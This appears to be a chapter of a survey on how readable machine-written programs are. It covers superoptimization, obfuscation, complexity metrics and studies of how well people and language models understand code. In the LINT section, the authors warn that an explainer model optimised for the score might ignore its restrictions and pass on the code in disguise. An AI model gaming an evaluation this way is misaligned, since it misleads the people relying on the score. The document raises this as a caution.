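*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a system that finds the shortest machine-code program for a given function. It tries every possible sequence of instructions, shortest first, and stops when one gives the right outputs. A very small example is the sign function, which returns 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. A person would normally write it like this:

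```python
def sign(x):
    if x > 0:
        return 1
    if x < 0:
        return -1
    return 0
```

An ordinary compiler turned this function into nine machine instructions. According to Massalin, most programmers would need eight, and clever ones six. The search found a program with four. It uses two storage locations, d0 and d1, and the carry, a single bit that the processor sets when a calculation overflows. The number x starts in d0, and the answer ends up in d1.

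| Instruction | What it does | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `add.l d0,d0` | doubles d0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 becomes d1 − d1 − carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | d0 becomes 0 − d0 − carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 becomes d1 + d1 + carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The processor marks a negative number with a 1 in its leftmost bit. Doubling the number pushes that bit out into the carry, so after the first instruction the carry shows whether x was negative. The second instruction stores the result in d1 as −1 or 0. The third sets the carry to 1 unless x was zero, and the fourth combines the two facts. Altogether, the program computes

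sign(x) = [x ≠ 0] − 2 × [x < 0]

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The formula is simple, but it is hard to see in the instructions. The ordinary version has a line for each case, while the optimised version contains no comparisons. Its third instruction calculates a number that nothing uses, purely for the effect on the carry. Massalin calls the logic "really convoluted" and worked out the explanation after the search had finished. The search didn't need an explanation because it tested each candidate by running it on −1000, 0 and 456, then on every whole number from −1024 to 1024. It got through 50,000 candidates a second.

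Another of Massalin's programs converts eight-digit decimal numbers to binary, and near its end it multiplies by 55,536 without explanation. At that point, the program holds the first four digits, H, and the last four, L, as the single number 65,536 × H + L. The correct result is 10,000 × H + L, so the program must subtract (65,536 − 10,000) × H, or 55,536 × H. For 12,345,678, that is 80,877,102 − 68,531,424 = 12,345,678.

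A patient reader can work out the reason for 55,536 because it follows from arithmetic, unlike the fitted weights in the job-scheduling program described earlier.

Exhaustive search took several hours to produce a program of 12 instructions, so it can't write a whole world model. Its results are more useful as small parts of larger programs. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, adopted the technique for a widely used compiler. Readability doesn't suffer there, because programmers read the source code, not the machine code. But when the search produces the code hypothesis itself, there is no clearer original to read.

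### Obfuscation

Companies obfuscate software to make it harder to copy or tamper with. The following program is an obfuscated version of the corridor program, and it returns the same result as the original for every input.

```python
def f(a, b, c, d):
    e, s = a + d, 3
    while s:
        if s == 3:
            s = 0 if e in c else 2 - (e != b)
        elif s == 2:
            s = 0 if b + d in c else 4
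        elif s == 4:
            b, s = b + d, 1
        elif a * (a + 1) % 2 == 0:
            a, s = e, 0
        else:
            b, s = a - d, 2
    return a, b
```

It combines three common techniques. Single letters replace the names, so nothing indicates that `c` is the set of walls. A loop chooses each step according to the number `s`, so the steps no longer run from top to bottom, and a reader has to keep track of `s` to know their order. The last branch is dead code. It would run only if a × (a + 1) were odd, but one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, so their product is always even. A test whose result is fixed but hard to see is called an opaque predicate.

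A program can also become hard to read without anyone intending it. The networks that Kohler and colleagues converted to code have variables called `y0` and `s[0]` because no better names were available. The empty fields in PatchWorld's household program take up a reader's time, just as deliberate dead code would.

Several experiments have measured how much such changes hinder people. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# programmers to find defects in short pieces of code. The variable names were single letters, abbreviations or whole words, and every programmer worked with all three styles. They were 19% faster on average with whole words. Abbreviations were not significantly better than single letters, which suggests that extra characters help only if they convey the name's meaning.

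Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) studied much smaller details in *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code*. They collected short patterns from C programs known to be confusing. For example, `b = a++` copies `a` into `b` and then adds 1 to `a`, which is clearer when written as `b = a` followed by `a = a + 1`. In the main experiment, 73 participants worked out by hand what tiny programs would print, with and without the patterns. Of the 19 patterns tested, 15 caused significantly more mistakes. In a second experiment, 43 participants also made fewer mistakes on larger programs when such patterns were removed. A reader who misreads a line in this way forms a wrong belief about the program and may not notice the mistake.

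Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2014) compared two obfuscation techniques in *A Family of Experiments to Assess the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*. In five experiments, students from four universities tried to understand or tamper with two Java network applications. Some received the plain code, and others received code with meaningless names or opaque predicates. Meaningless names did more to stop the students from tampering, although opaque predicates are the more sophisticated technique. The participants were students and the applications were small, so the ranking of the two techniques might differ for experts or much larger programs.

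These results are fairly good news for programs that language models write, since such programs usually have meaningful names. For example, PatchWorld's program for a grid game called BabyAI describes each object by its distance from the player, such as "3 steps in front". The branch for moving forward changes nothing and has the comment "Movement doesn't change object positions in this environment". A reader can see at once that this is wrong, because a step forward brings everything ahead one step closer. The mistake would be harder to notice without the names and the comment, because the reader would see only an empty branch for one of many unexplained actions.

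## Measuring readability from the program's text

Testing whether people understand a program takes volunteers and hours of their time, while a computer can score the program's text in a fraction of a second. *Key Software Metrics* reports that hundreds of complexity scores have been proposed, and argues that no single one is enough because complexity has many attributes. The best-known scores depend on a program's length, branches or vocabulary. Others come from models trained on readers' opinions.

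### Length

The previous section based its reading times on line counts, but a programmer can fit almost any amount of work on one line. Lamp programs A, B and C each take one line, yet they are 6, 29 and 45 bytes long (an ordinary character is one byte). But the byte count also goes up when a programmer replaces `c` with `walls`, even though Hofmeister and colleagues found that whole words help readers.

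Counting the nodes of a syntax tree avoids this problem. Before running a program, the computer converts its text into a tree in which each operation branches to the values it works on. In program A, the operation `!=` has the branches `a` and `b`, which makes three nodes. Program B has 15 and program C has 25, though exact counts depend on the software that builds the tree. Spaces, the length of names and comments, including misleading ones, don't affect the count.

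Another option is to measure the file's size after compression. A compressor such as gzip replaces repeated text with short references to an earlier occurrence, so thirty nearly identical branches take up little more room than one. Thousands of fitted constants still take up a lot of room because their digits have no pattern. Compressed size therefore comes closer than raw length to counting the separate things a reader has to learn. It doesn't work for very short programs, because gzip adds 18 bytes to every file, which is three times the length of program A.

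### The shortest possible program

The ideal behind compression is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity of some data x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K_U(x) = the smallest length, in bits, of any program p such that U(p) = x

Here U is a programming language, and U(p) is what the program p prints in that language. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a short loop can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. For a code hypothesis, x can be the table of its predictions, which for the lamp is 0, 1, 1, 0.

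Changing the language changes the result by at most a constant. Suppose an interpreter for language L, written in Python, is c bits long. Putting it in front of any program in L gives a Python program with the same output, so K_Python(x) ≤ K_L(x) + c. The same argument works in the other direction with a different constant. Neither constant depends on x, so for very long data the choice of language hardly matters.

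The choice of language can matter a great deal for small hypotheses. Python expresses the lamp's rule with one operation, `!=`. A language whose only operation is NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1, needs four operations. A language for building neural networks has no `!=`, and program B may be the natural way to write the rule. The length penalty in Scientist AI has the same weakness, since a change of language can shift the odds between two theories.

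No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for all data. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could use it to search all bit strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above 1,000,000 bits. But this longer program would be a description of that string far shorter than 1,000,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers can only find upper limits on the complexity, by finding short programs that print the data.

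Even an exact calculation of Kolmogorov complexity would not identify the clearest program. Programs A, B and C make the same four predictions, and those predictions have a single Kolmogorov complexity. This value sets a minimum length for all three programs but gives no other reason to prefer one of them.

### Branches

In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed a score based on a program's flowchart, where boxes stand for steps and arrows show which step can follow which. The cyclomatic complexity of a single function is

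M = arrows − boxes + 2

which equals the number of yes/no decisions plus one. The corridor program's flowchart has 10 arrows and 8 boxes, counting one shared exit, so M = 4. This agrees with its three `if` statements. The obfuscated version contains seven decisions and scores 8. One of the seven is the opaque predicate, so the score includes a route that the program can never take.

M is the number of independent paths, a basic set that combines to form all the others. M is usually much smaller than the total number of paths. The program with 30 branches in a row scores 31, although it has more than a billion paths.

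The score also doesn't measure complexity outside the branches. Programs A, B and C all score 1, as does a printed network with 20,000 weights if its text uses `max` instead of `if`. Massalin's four instructions are harder to follow than the ordinary version of the sign function from the previous section, but they get a better score, 1 instead of 3, because they contain no branches.

### Vocabulary

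Maurice Halstead's *Elements of Software Science* (1977) treats a program as a sequence of symbols. Operators are symbols that do something, such as `+` or a call to a function, while operands are the variables and constants they act on. Halstead's formulas use four counts:

- n1 is the number of distinct operators.
- n2 is the number of distinct operands.
- N1 is the total number of operators, including repeats.
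- N2 is the total number of operands, including repeats.

With n = n1 + n2 and N = N1 + N2, the main scores are

volume V = N log₂ n

difficulty D = (n1 / 2) × (N2 / n2)

effort E = D × V

Volume is the number of bits needed to write down the program if every symbol has a code of the same length. Picking one of n distinct symbols takes log₂ n bits, and the program contains N symbols in total. Difficulty rises with the number of distinct operators and with the average number of times each operand appears. The table gives the scores for the lamp programs, with function calls counted as operators and brackets and commas ignored.

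| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct operators, n1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Distinct operands, n2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total operators, N1 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Total operands, N2 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Volume, V | 4.8 | 47.5 | 83.0 |
| Difficulty, D | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Effort, E | 2.4 | 152 | 360 |

The order matches most people's impression of the three programs. The exact numbers mean less because they depend on what counts as an operator. IBM's *Halstead effort* describes a tool that counts types of statement, and SciTools' *Halstead* describes one that also counts keywords and punctuation. If each pair of brackets and each comma counts as an operator, program B's effort roughly doubles to 316, but program A's stays at 2.4.

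Halstead also intended effort to predict how long a programmer needs, and divided it by 18 to get a time in seconds. By this rule, program A takes 0.13 seconds, program B 8.5 and program C 20. In a technical note, the American standards institute NIST (2018) objects that this treats counts of symbols as counts of mental events that nobody can observe, and finds the effort scores less plausible than those that describe the program itself.

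The formulas ignore the meaning of names. If program A becomes `qx7 != zzk`, it still has one operator and two operands, and its effort is still 2.4. Replacing every meaningful name in a 4,000-line program with a meaningless one would also leave its score unchanged, as long as different variables kept different names. The formulas also treat all constants alike, so the unexplained 55,536 in Massalin's number converter counts as one operand, just as a 0 would.

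### Models trained on readers' ratings

Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, started from readers' opinions. They asked 120 computer science students to rate 100 snippets of Java code from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable), giving 12,000 ratings. The snippets came from open-source projects. They kept the snippets short, at an average of 7.7 lines, so that the ratings would reflect surface features such as spacing more than the difficulty of the underlying problem. The students agreed only moderately. On average, a student's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the group's average, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

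Buse and Weimer then described each snippet by 25 numbers, such as its average line length, and trained several kinds of machine-learning model to predict whether its average rating was above 3.14. The best models correctly classified about 75% to 80% of the snippets left out of their training. One model's output had a correlation of 0.71 with the average rating, higher than the typical student's ratings had. That doesn't make it a better judge than a student, because Buse and Weimer trained it to predict the average, while each student gave a personal opinion.

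The most useful features were line length and the number of names per line. The average length of names, the number of loops and the number of `if` statements were much less informative, and the model's scores were at most weakly related to cyclomatic complexity. The software scored a program of 98,000 lines in under 16 seconds.

Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, argued that 25 features were too many for 100 snippets and that some of them were really measuring size. For example, the number of times the most common character appeared had a correlation of 0.84 with the total number of characters. Their own model of the same ratings has only three variables:

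z = 8.87 − 0.033 V + 0.40 × lines − 1.5 H

probability that a snippet is readable = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

V is Halstead's volume, and H is the entropy of the text, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the text. H is higher when the text uses more distinct characters and uses them more evenly. This model classified the snippets better than the 25 features did. Volume and line count alone explained about half of the variation in the average ratings. Once the model included volume, Halstead's difficulty and effort added nothing useful, although some methods of searching for simple programs use effort as the score to minimise.

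The formula gives program A a 99.7% chance of being readable, program B 90% and program C 68%. The order is right, but even program C comes out as probably readable. These one-line programs are shorter than any snippet in the data, so the percentages are only a rough illustration.

The formula also gives a higher score to snippets with more lines if their volume stays the same. A snippet with a volume of 150, an entropy of 4.5 and 8 lines has a z of 0.37, which gives a probability of 59%. Spreading the same code over 10 lines raises z to 1.17 and the probability to 76%, ignoring a slight change in entropy. The extra space may well make the code more pleasant to read, but it doesn't make the program simpler.

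There is little evidence that either model works well on programs as long as most code hypotheses. The snippets that people rated were 4 to 11 lines long. When Posnett and colleagues applied the models to whole functions from a search-engine library, a version of Buse and Weimer's model classified every function longer than about 200 lines as less readable. The three-variable model still separated long functions into readable and unreadable ones, but there were no human ratings to check its classifications against.

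Readers' ratings may be a poor guide to how understandable code is. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five experienced software engineers rank eight Java methods (named blocks of code) by how hard they were to understand. Ratings of the same methods by 44 students agreed only weakly with the engineers' ranking. The time the students took to work out a method's output for a given input agreed best. These comparisons are rough because they cover only eight methods, but they suggest that a model can predict ratings well and still be a poor measure of understanding.

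### Scores compared with measured understanding

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, tested what readers had learned from the code. They took 50 Java methods of 30 to 70 lines from ten projects and calculated 121 metrics. Most of the metrics, such as cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's volume and a readability model, described the code. Others described the documentation or the reader's experience.

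The 63 participants were mostly students and included 13 professional developers. Each read up to eight methods and could look at the surrounding code and search the web. When a participant claimed to understand a method, the software hid it and displayed three questions, such as what an abbreviation meant or why the method called another one. The study produced 444 evaluations.

After removing near-duplicates, Scalabrino and colleagues compared 73 metrics with five measures of understanding, including correct answers and reading time, and found that none of the metrics was a useful predictor. They used Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. In absolute value, the strongest correlation was 0.16, and 51 of the metrics stayed below 0.1 on every measure. One of the strongest correlations was the opposite of what would be expected. Readers gave slightly fewer correct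 answers about methods whose parts shared more vocabulary, although shared vocabulary ought to help them.

Combining metrics helped somewhat, but the best model still misclassified a third of the evaluations when predicting whether a reader would answer at least two of the three questions correctly. Predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes on average, compared with an average reading time of 143 seconds.

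Much of the difficulty comes from differences between readers. Understanding varied slightly more between developers who read the same method than between methods read by the same developer. In about a fifth of the evaluations, a participant claimed to understand a method and then got at least two of the three questions wrong. Scalabrino and colleagues also interviewed five developers about four of the methods. All five mentioned the quality of names, which Halstead's formulas leave out. One developer said that repeated code can help because the brain skips it, but then complained of having to check that every line repeated the same argument, which is work that compressed size does not measure.

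The study is good evidence that these metrics cannot distinguish between programs of similar size. It provides little evidence about large differences in size, because every method had between 30 and 70 lines. It does not show that LeaPR's 50,000 lines of chess features are as easy to read as WorldCoder's hundred lines.

The negative result has held up fairly well. A smaller version of the study, published in 2017 with 46 developers and 324 evaluations, found ten metrics weakly correlated with reading time, but only one of those correlations remained in the larger sample. Other researchers reanalysed the 2017 data and found that combinations of metrics had a small but significant relationship with understanding. According to *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020), they also warned that the sample was small and that the snippets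 had not been chosen to test for such a relationship.

More elaborate inputs and models have not solved the problem. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) reports that adding warnings from program-checking software didn't help. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) cites a brain-activity study in which difficult algorithms demanded more mental effort even though their simple constructs kept their scores on the usual metrics low.

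De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, repeated the work of Scalabrino and colleagues with ten kinds of model and more data, combining the 50 methods with Buse and Weimer's 100 snippets. The models included GPT-5.4, a language model they used without examples and with its reasoning switched off. Predictions for a single snippet rarely beat two simple baselines, guessing at random and always choosing the most common answer. The largest average improvement over the better baseline was 33.4%.

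Comparing two snippets worked much better. De Silva and colleagues had models predict which of two snippets people would find easier on average, or whether they were about the same. The models beat the baselines in 96.8% of set-ups, by up to 159.8%. Predictions for individual developers were less consistent. A score from a program's text is therefore more useful for choosing between two versions of a code hypothesis than for certifying that one of them is readable.

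### Size and running time as stand-ins for a reader

Kohler and colleagues wanted to compare different kinds of program, such as decision trees and neural networks, without recruiting readers. They scored each program on the two parts of simulatability, using the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the work of following a single decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading all of it.

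They produced about 40,000 policies by training simple models to imitate neural networks that already performed well. The tasks included balancing a pole, controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, small neural networks, decision trees (which test one quantity at a time) or oblique trees (which test weighted sums of several quantities).

The scores were nearly useless at first because policies of the same kind had almost the same size and speed, even when one had many times more parameters than another. This happened because the script that loads a saved policy is much the same for any policy, and a software library can do thousands of multiplications in a single optimised operation. The scores also conflicted with earlier user studies, in which people found trees of some sizes easier to interpret than others. Kohler and colleagues therefore unfolded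 every policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time, and ran all the programs on the same processors. The scores then reflected how much each policy had to calculate.

The unfolded trees ran faster than the neural networks, which agrees with user studies that found trees easier to understand than equations. When compared by size, however, a neural network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The two results differ because a tree uses only part of its text for each decision, while a network uses all of it. A balanced tree with 127 tests, for example, needs only seven of them to reach an answer, but someone who wants to know everything it might do has to read all 127.

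No kind of policy was best on every task. A neural network gave the best balance of performance and simplicity in a moon-landing task, and a tree did in the table-tennis game Pong. Simpler policies didn't always play worse, and in Pong the most complicated ones didn't play well enough to count as solving the game. None of the policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each moment.

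Both scores are imperfect substitutes for a human reader. A processor multiplies a speed by 30.830 about as quickly as it checks whether the speed is above 3, but a person working by hand takes longer to multiply. Unfolding also replaces a program's structure with a long list of steps, and all the unfolded policies use names like `s[0]`, so the scores don't measure how much good organisation or names would help. Kohler and colleagues compared their results with earlier user studies but did not test the unfolded programs on readers.

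Loops are a further difficulty. If the number of repetitions depends on the situation, the unfolded program's length changes from step to step, so it has no single size. Kohler and colleagues say that such programs need more work. Many code hypotheses have loops of this kind, for instance any that go through a list of objects on the screen.

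## Testing whether a reader understands the program

Since scores computed from a program's text predict understanding poorly, some researchers give the program to a reader and test what the reader can do with it. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning, and the highest requires such a test. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in symbols, as WorldCoder does. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, and they must perform better than people who studied only the data.

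Printing a program isn't enough to meet the ultra-strong standard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends this standard for AI systems that do research, because it lets experiments measure the quality of an explanation.

### People reading logic programs

Nobody tested a system against the ultra-strong standard for decades, mainly for lack of a measurable definition of comprehension. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, modelled theirs on school reading tests. For a group of people S and a program P,

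C(S, P) = the average accuracy with which people from S, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again, use it to classify new cases

The same program can therefore have different scores for different groups. The programs in their experiments were in Prolog, a language in which a program is a list of facts and rules. This program is modelled on one of their examples:

```prolog
mother(anna,ben).
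father(tom,anna).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p(A,C) :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the question is whether `p(tom,ben)` is true. Tom is Anna's father, so `p1(tom,anna)` is true. Anna is Ben's mother, so `p1(anna,ben)` is true. The last rule then makes `p(tom,ben)` true. A reader who notices that `p1` means "parent" and `p` means "grandparent" can skip these steps.

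In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course answered seven questions about each of four programs. The programs defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, each under the name `p`. Some students saw `father` and `mother` in the rules, and others saw `q1` and `q2`. Each student saw two of the programs with the helper concept `p1` and two without it.

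The helper can make a program much shorter. A great-grandparent is three links away, and each link can be a father or a mother, so the program needs 2³ = 8 rules without the helper and only three with it. But the helper didn't improve scores in general. The clearest sign of a benefit came from the great-grandparent program, where students who saw `q1` and `q2` and had not yet tried to name the concept answered about 1.6 more of the seven questions correctly with the helper. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09).

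Familiar names did help. Students who could say what a program meant also answered more questions correctly, but asking them to think of a name before answering the questions made no difference. So being able to name the concept may be a sign of understanding rather than its cause.

The ancestor program was short but had the lowest scores, and only 32 of the 78 students named it correctly. Its definition refers to itself, since an ancestor is either a parent or a parent of an ancestor. Every student also saw it last, so tiredness may have lowered the scores.

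The second experiment tested the ultra-strong standard. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as a question about chemical reactions, and a learning system called Metagol inferred the four rules from examples. They gave the same examples to 22 students, and only one found the rules. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. Another 21 students, who read the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33.

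The improvement is large, though the starting score was very low. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points on those alone. The students presumably chose "don't know" often or applied a wrong rule of their own. Even with a score of 4.33, they missed more than a third of the questions, although they had studied the language and had only four rules to read. Readers may therefore struggle more with longer programs.

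### Explanations that made players worse

Reading a machine's hypothesis can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

E = C_ex − C

where C_ex is the accuracy of people who have studied an explanation of the machine's hypothesis, and C is the accuracy of people who have studied only examples. An explanation is beneficial if E is positive and harmful if E is negative.

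They first tried noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and found no consistent effect in three trials, partly because many adults already played well. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which a player wins by occupying all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and winning lines are equivalent in the two games, but few people would notice.

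A learning system wrote a winning strategy as a logic program, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. The strategy uses pairs. A pair is two of a player's cells in a line whose third cell is free. If a player can win in two moves, the right move creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one. Under the rule for winning in three moves, the player first makes a single pair, and a later position must have no pairs and allow the two-move rule to be applied.

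The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online who had neither very high nor very low scores on a first test. During training, half saw the explanations and half saw only the correct moves. The explanations helped in positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no difference in positions that could be won in one. In three-move positions, people who had seen the explanations got worse (p = 0.005) and ended up scoring lower than the other group.

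Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation has to be small enough to learn, and applying it has to take less mental work than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move fails the second condition, since looking for a winning move is already easy. For the first condition, they compare the number of possible programs with the number that a person can search:

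B = m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of rule templates, p the number of basic concepts, j the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n the number of rules that people can handle. In the Island Game, m is 4 and both p and j are 2, so the limit B is 2^(5n) programs. The researchers used the players' written descriptions of their strategies to estimate n, which came to two for people recruited online and four for a group of students. The limits are therefore 1,024 and about a million programs. The three-move strategy has seven rules when written out in full, which corresponds to about 34 billion programs.

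These limits need testing on new games, because the researchers estimated them from the same trial that the limits are meant to explain. The student group was also too small to confirm the harm, since only two students went without explanations. But the online group's result is a reason to consider that a correct hypothesis could leave its reader worse off than no explanation would.

### When language models write the explanation

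Language models can now translate a program into everyday words, which might make a difficult program easier to learn. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* on a problem about finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best first test divides the suspect parts as evenly as possible. With eight suspects, splitting them four and four provides one bit of information, while separating one from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits.

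A learning system wrote programs for choosing a test, and several language models explained the programs. Other language models graded the explanations, and people checked the best ones for mistakes. Of the 144 participants whose results counted, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. All 144 then chose tests for circuits, water pipes and searches through an ordered list.

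The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks. In a later analysis of the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations helped with circuits but the language models' did not. This analysis was exploratory, so the benefit of expert explanations is uncertain.

The grades that language models gave the explanations were a poor guide to what people learned. These judges graded the new explanations higher than the hand-made templates from earlier trials, including the Island Game, but did not penalise the new ones for being long. The models involved, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by now. Newer ones may explain better, but higher grades from another language model would not be enough to show that.

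### Rebuilding a program from its explanation

A more demanding use of a machine reader is to check whether it can do something with the explanation. In 2023 Bashir and colleagues proposed the LINT score (short for "LLM-based interpretability"), which they calculated with GPT-4. One copy of the language model, the explainer, reads a program and describes it in plain words. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to write the program again. The score is the similarity between the behaviour of the two programs:

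LINT(Π, B) = (1/n) Σ B(π, L_r(L_e(π, G, C), G))

The sum runs over the n programs π in a set Π. L_e is the explainer, L_r is the reconstructor, and G is a description of the programming language. B measures similarity from 0 to 1. The reconstructor gets five attempts at each program, and the best one counts.

C stands for the restrictions on the explainer, which must write for someone who doesn't program, avoid jargon, and not go through the code line by line. Without such restrictions, the explainer could list all the weights of a neural network and the reconstructor could copy them, but neither the description nor the program would be any clearer. A third copy of the model checks the explanations for jargon and sends back any that contain it.

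Bashir and colleagues first tested ten plain C programs for familiar tasks, such as sorting and calculating factorials, and ten programs for the same tasks from the winners of an obfuscated code contest. The plain programs all scored 1.0, and the obfuscated ones all scored 0.0. One contest program lists the subsets of a set and marks the items to leave out by flipping a bit in each one's first character. The explainer wrote only that some items are "greater than normal", so a reader would learn almost nothing from the explanation.

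They then tested 20 policies that a search program had written for MicroRTS, a strategy game. To make the policies harder to read, they added lines that never affect a move. The last column of the table compares each policy with another chosen at random from the same set.

| Agreement with the original policy | No lines added | 10 useless lines | 23 useless lines | Random other policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
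| Same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Same match result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 | 0.615 |

Most actions in the game are routine, such as workers collecting resources, so an agreement of 0.732 is less impressive than it sounds. When the original program contained 23 useless lines, a program rebuilt from the explanation was no closer to it than a policy picked at random. Useless code like that in PatchWorld's household program may therefore mislead machine readers as well as human ones.

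A high score doesn't show how much the explanation conveyed. The ten C tasks are so well known that "it sorts a list" would be enough for GPT-4 to write a working program, perhaps with a different method. One of the game policies has the same problem. Its original code trains workers first because that instruction is in an inner loop, which runs before everything else. The rebuilt program has no inner loop, but it also trains workers first because the player can't produce anything else at the start of a match. LINT compares only behaviour, so it doesn't detect this difference.

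Bashir and colleagues point out that a language model may draw on more knowledge than the intended reader has, so it can interpret a policy that would baffle a beginner. Conversely, it may fail to interpret a policy that the reader understands if the programming language is absent from its training data. They also advise against optimising a system for LINT, since the explainer might learn to ignore its restrictions and pass on the code in disguise. They consider studies with people the better standard but did not check their scores against human readers.

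### Newer reconstruction tests

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to models whose weights a language model wrote directly, as GPT-6 Astra did for Breakout. Claude Opus 5.5 described each finished model in at most 200 words, and a new session of Claude rebuilt it from the description.

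For 13 tasks such as multiplication and sorting, every rebuilt network was fully accurate on new examples. This is weak evidence that the descriptions helped, because Claude also reached 100% on all these tasks when it started without a description. Network size is better evidence, since networks rebuilt from a description had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while those built without one had 2,043 times as many. The descriptions evidently conveyed the compact method as well as the task.

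The largest test used an 865-line program that converts a picture into 9,996 numbers, which a standard statistical method then uses to predict activity in a viewer's brain. New sessions working from a 185-word summary wrote programs whose predictions had a correlation of 0.451 with the recorded activity, compared with 0.488 for the original. The statistical method accounts for part of this success because it fits separate weights to the recordings for each program, which can make up for some differences between the programs. Mehta and colleagues also compared the predictions directly and found that those from the rebuilt programs matched the original's more closely than those from a layer of AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, did.

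A 185-word summary can stand in for 865 lines of code partly because the reader supplies much of the content. The program relies on standard tools of vision science such as Gabor filters, which detect edges at a given angle. Claude can write one from the name alone, while a person who has never heard of them would need a much longer summary.

In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) use reconstruction to improve documentation. They call a description equivalent to a piece of code if a language model can write the code again from the description and the rest of the file. One of their examples is `soft_br`, a four-line function from a program that converts web pages to text. Its documentation was just "Soft breaks", and the model wrote a completely different function from it. The original changes two settings that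 other functions read later, so its effect isn't visible in its own four lines.

The system compares the rebuilt code with the original, adds the missing details to the description, and tries again, up to five times by default. It succeeded for 53.4% of the functions tested. Software developers judged the new descriptions more useful than human-written ones, which is encouraging because repeated correction could easily have turned them into line-by-line copies of the code. But the code itself stayed as hard to read as before.

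A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a program is unreadable, because the translator may have made an error. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) deliberately uses such errors, translating programs into words and back to produce slightly altered versions for testing software. A successful reconstruction can also mislead, because a language model that stands in for a human reader can bypass the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns. Mehta and colleagues' comparison without a description is useful for this reason.

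### Tracing a program and explaining it

A reader can also show some grasp of a program by working out its result. Here is a small example.

```python
def f(n):
    total, k = 0, 1
    while n > 0:
        total = total + k
        k = k + 2
        n = n - 1
    return total
```

A reader can trace `f(4)` by following the loop four times, which gives totals of 1, 4, 9 and 16. To explain the program, the reader has to notice that it adds up the first n odd numbers, which always total n². Someone who knows this can say at once that `f(1000)` is 1,000,000 and that the program never returns 50. A reader who can only trace the program has to follow the loop 1,000 times to get the first answer and has no obvious way to reach the second.

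Language models can trace programs that have no explanation of this kind. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used software to generate random programs in a simplified version of C. The programs have variable names drawn from the alphabet, random arithmetic, and nested loops and conditions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, correctly predicted the final value of every variable in one program with 492 lines, loops up to six levels deep and a cyclomatic complexity of 62.

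The program takes no input, so it has only one possible run, with 86 assignments. Gemini got the result of that run right, but this doesn't show that it could have described the program in a paragraph. Such a description may not exist, since nobody wrote the program for a purpose. An interpreter would also have found the right values, as it does for every program it can run to the end, readable or not.

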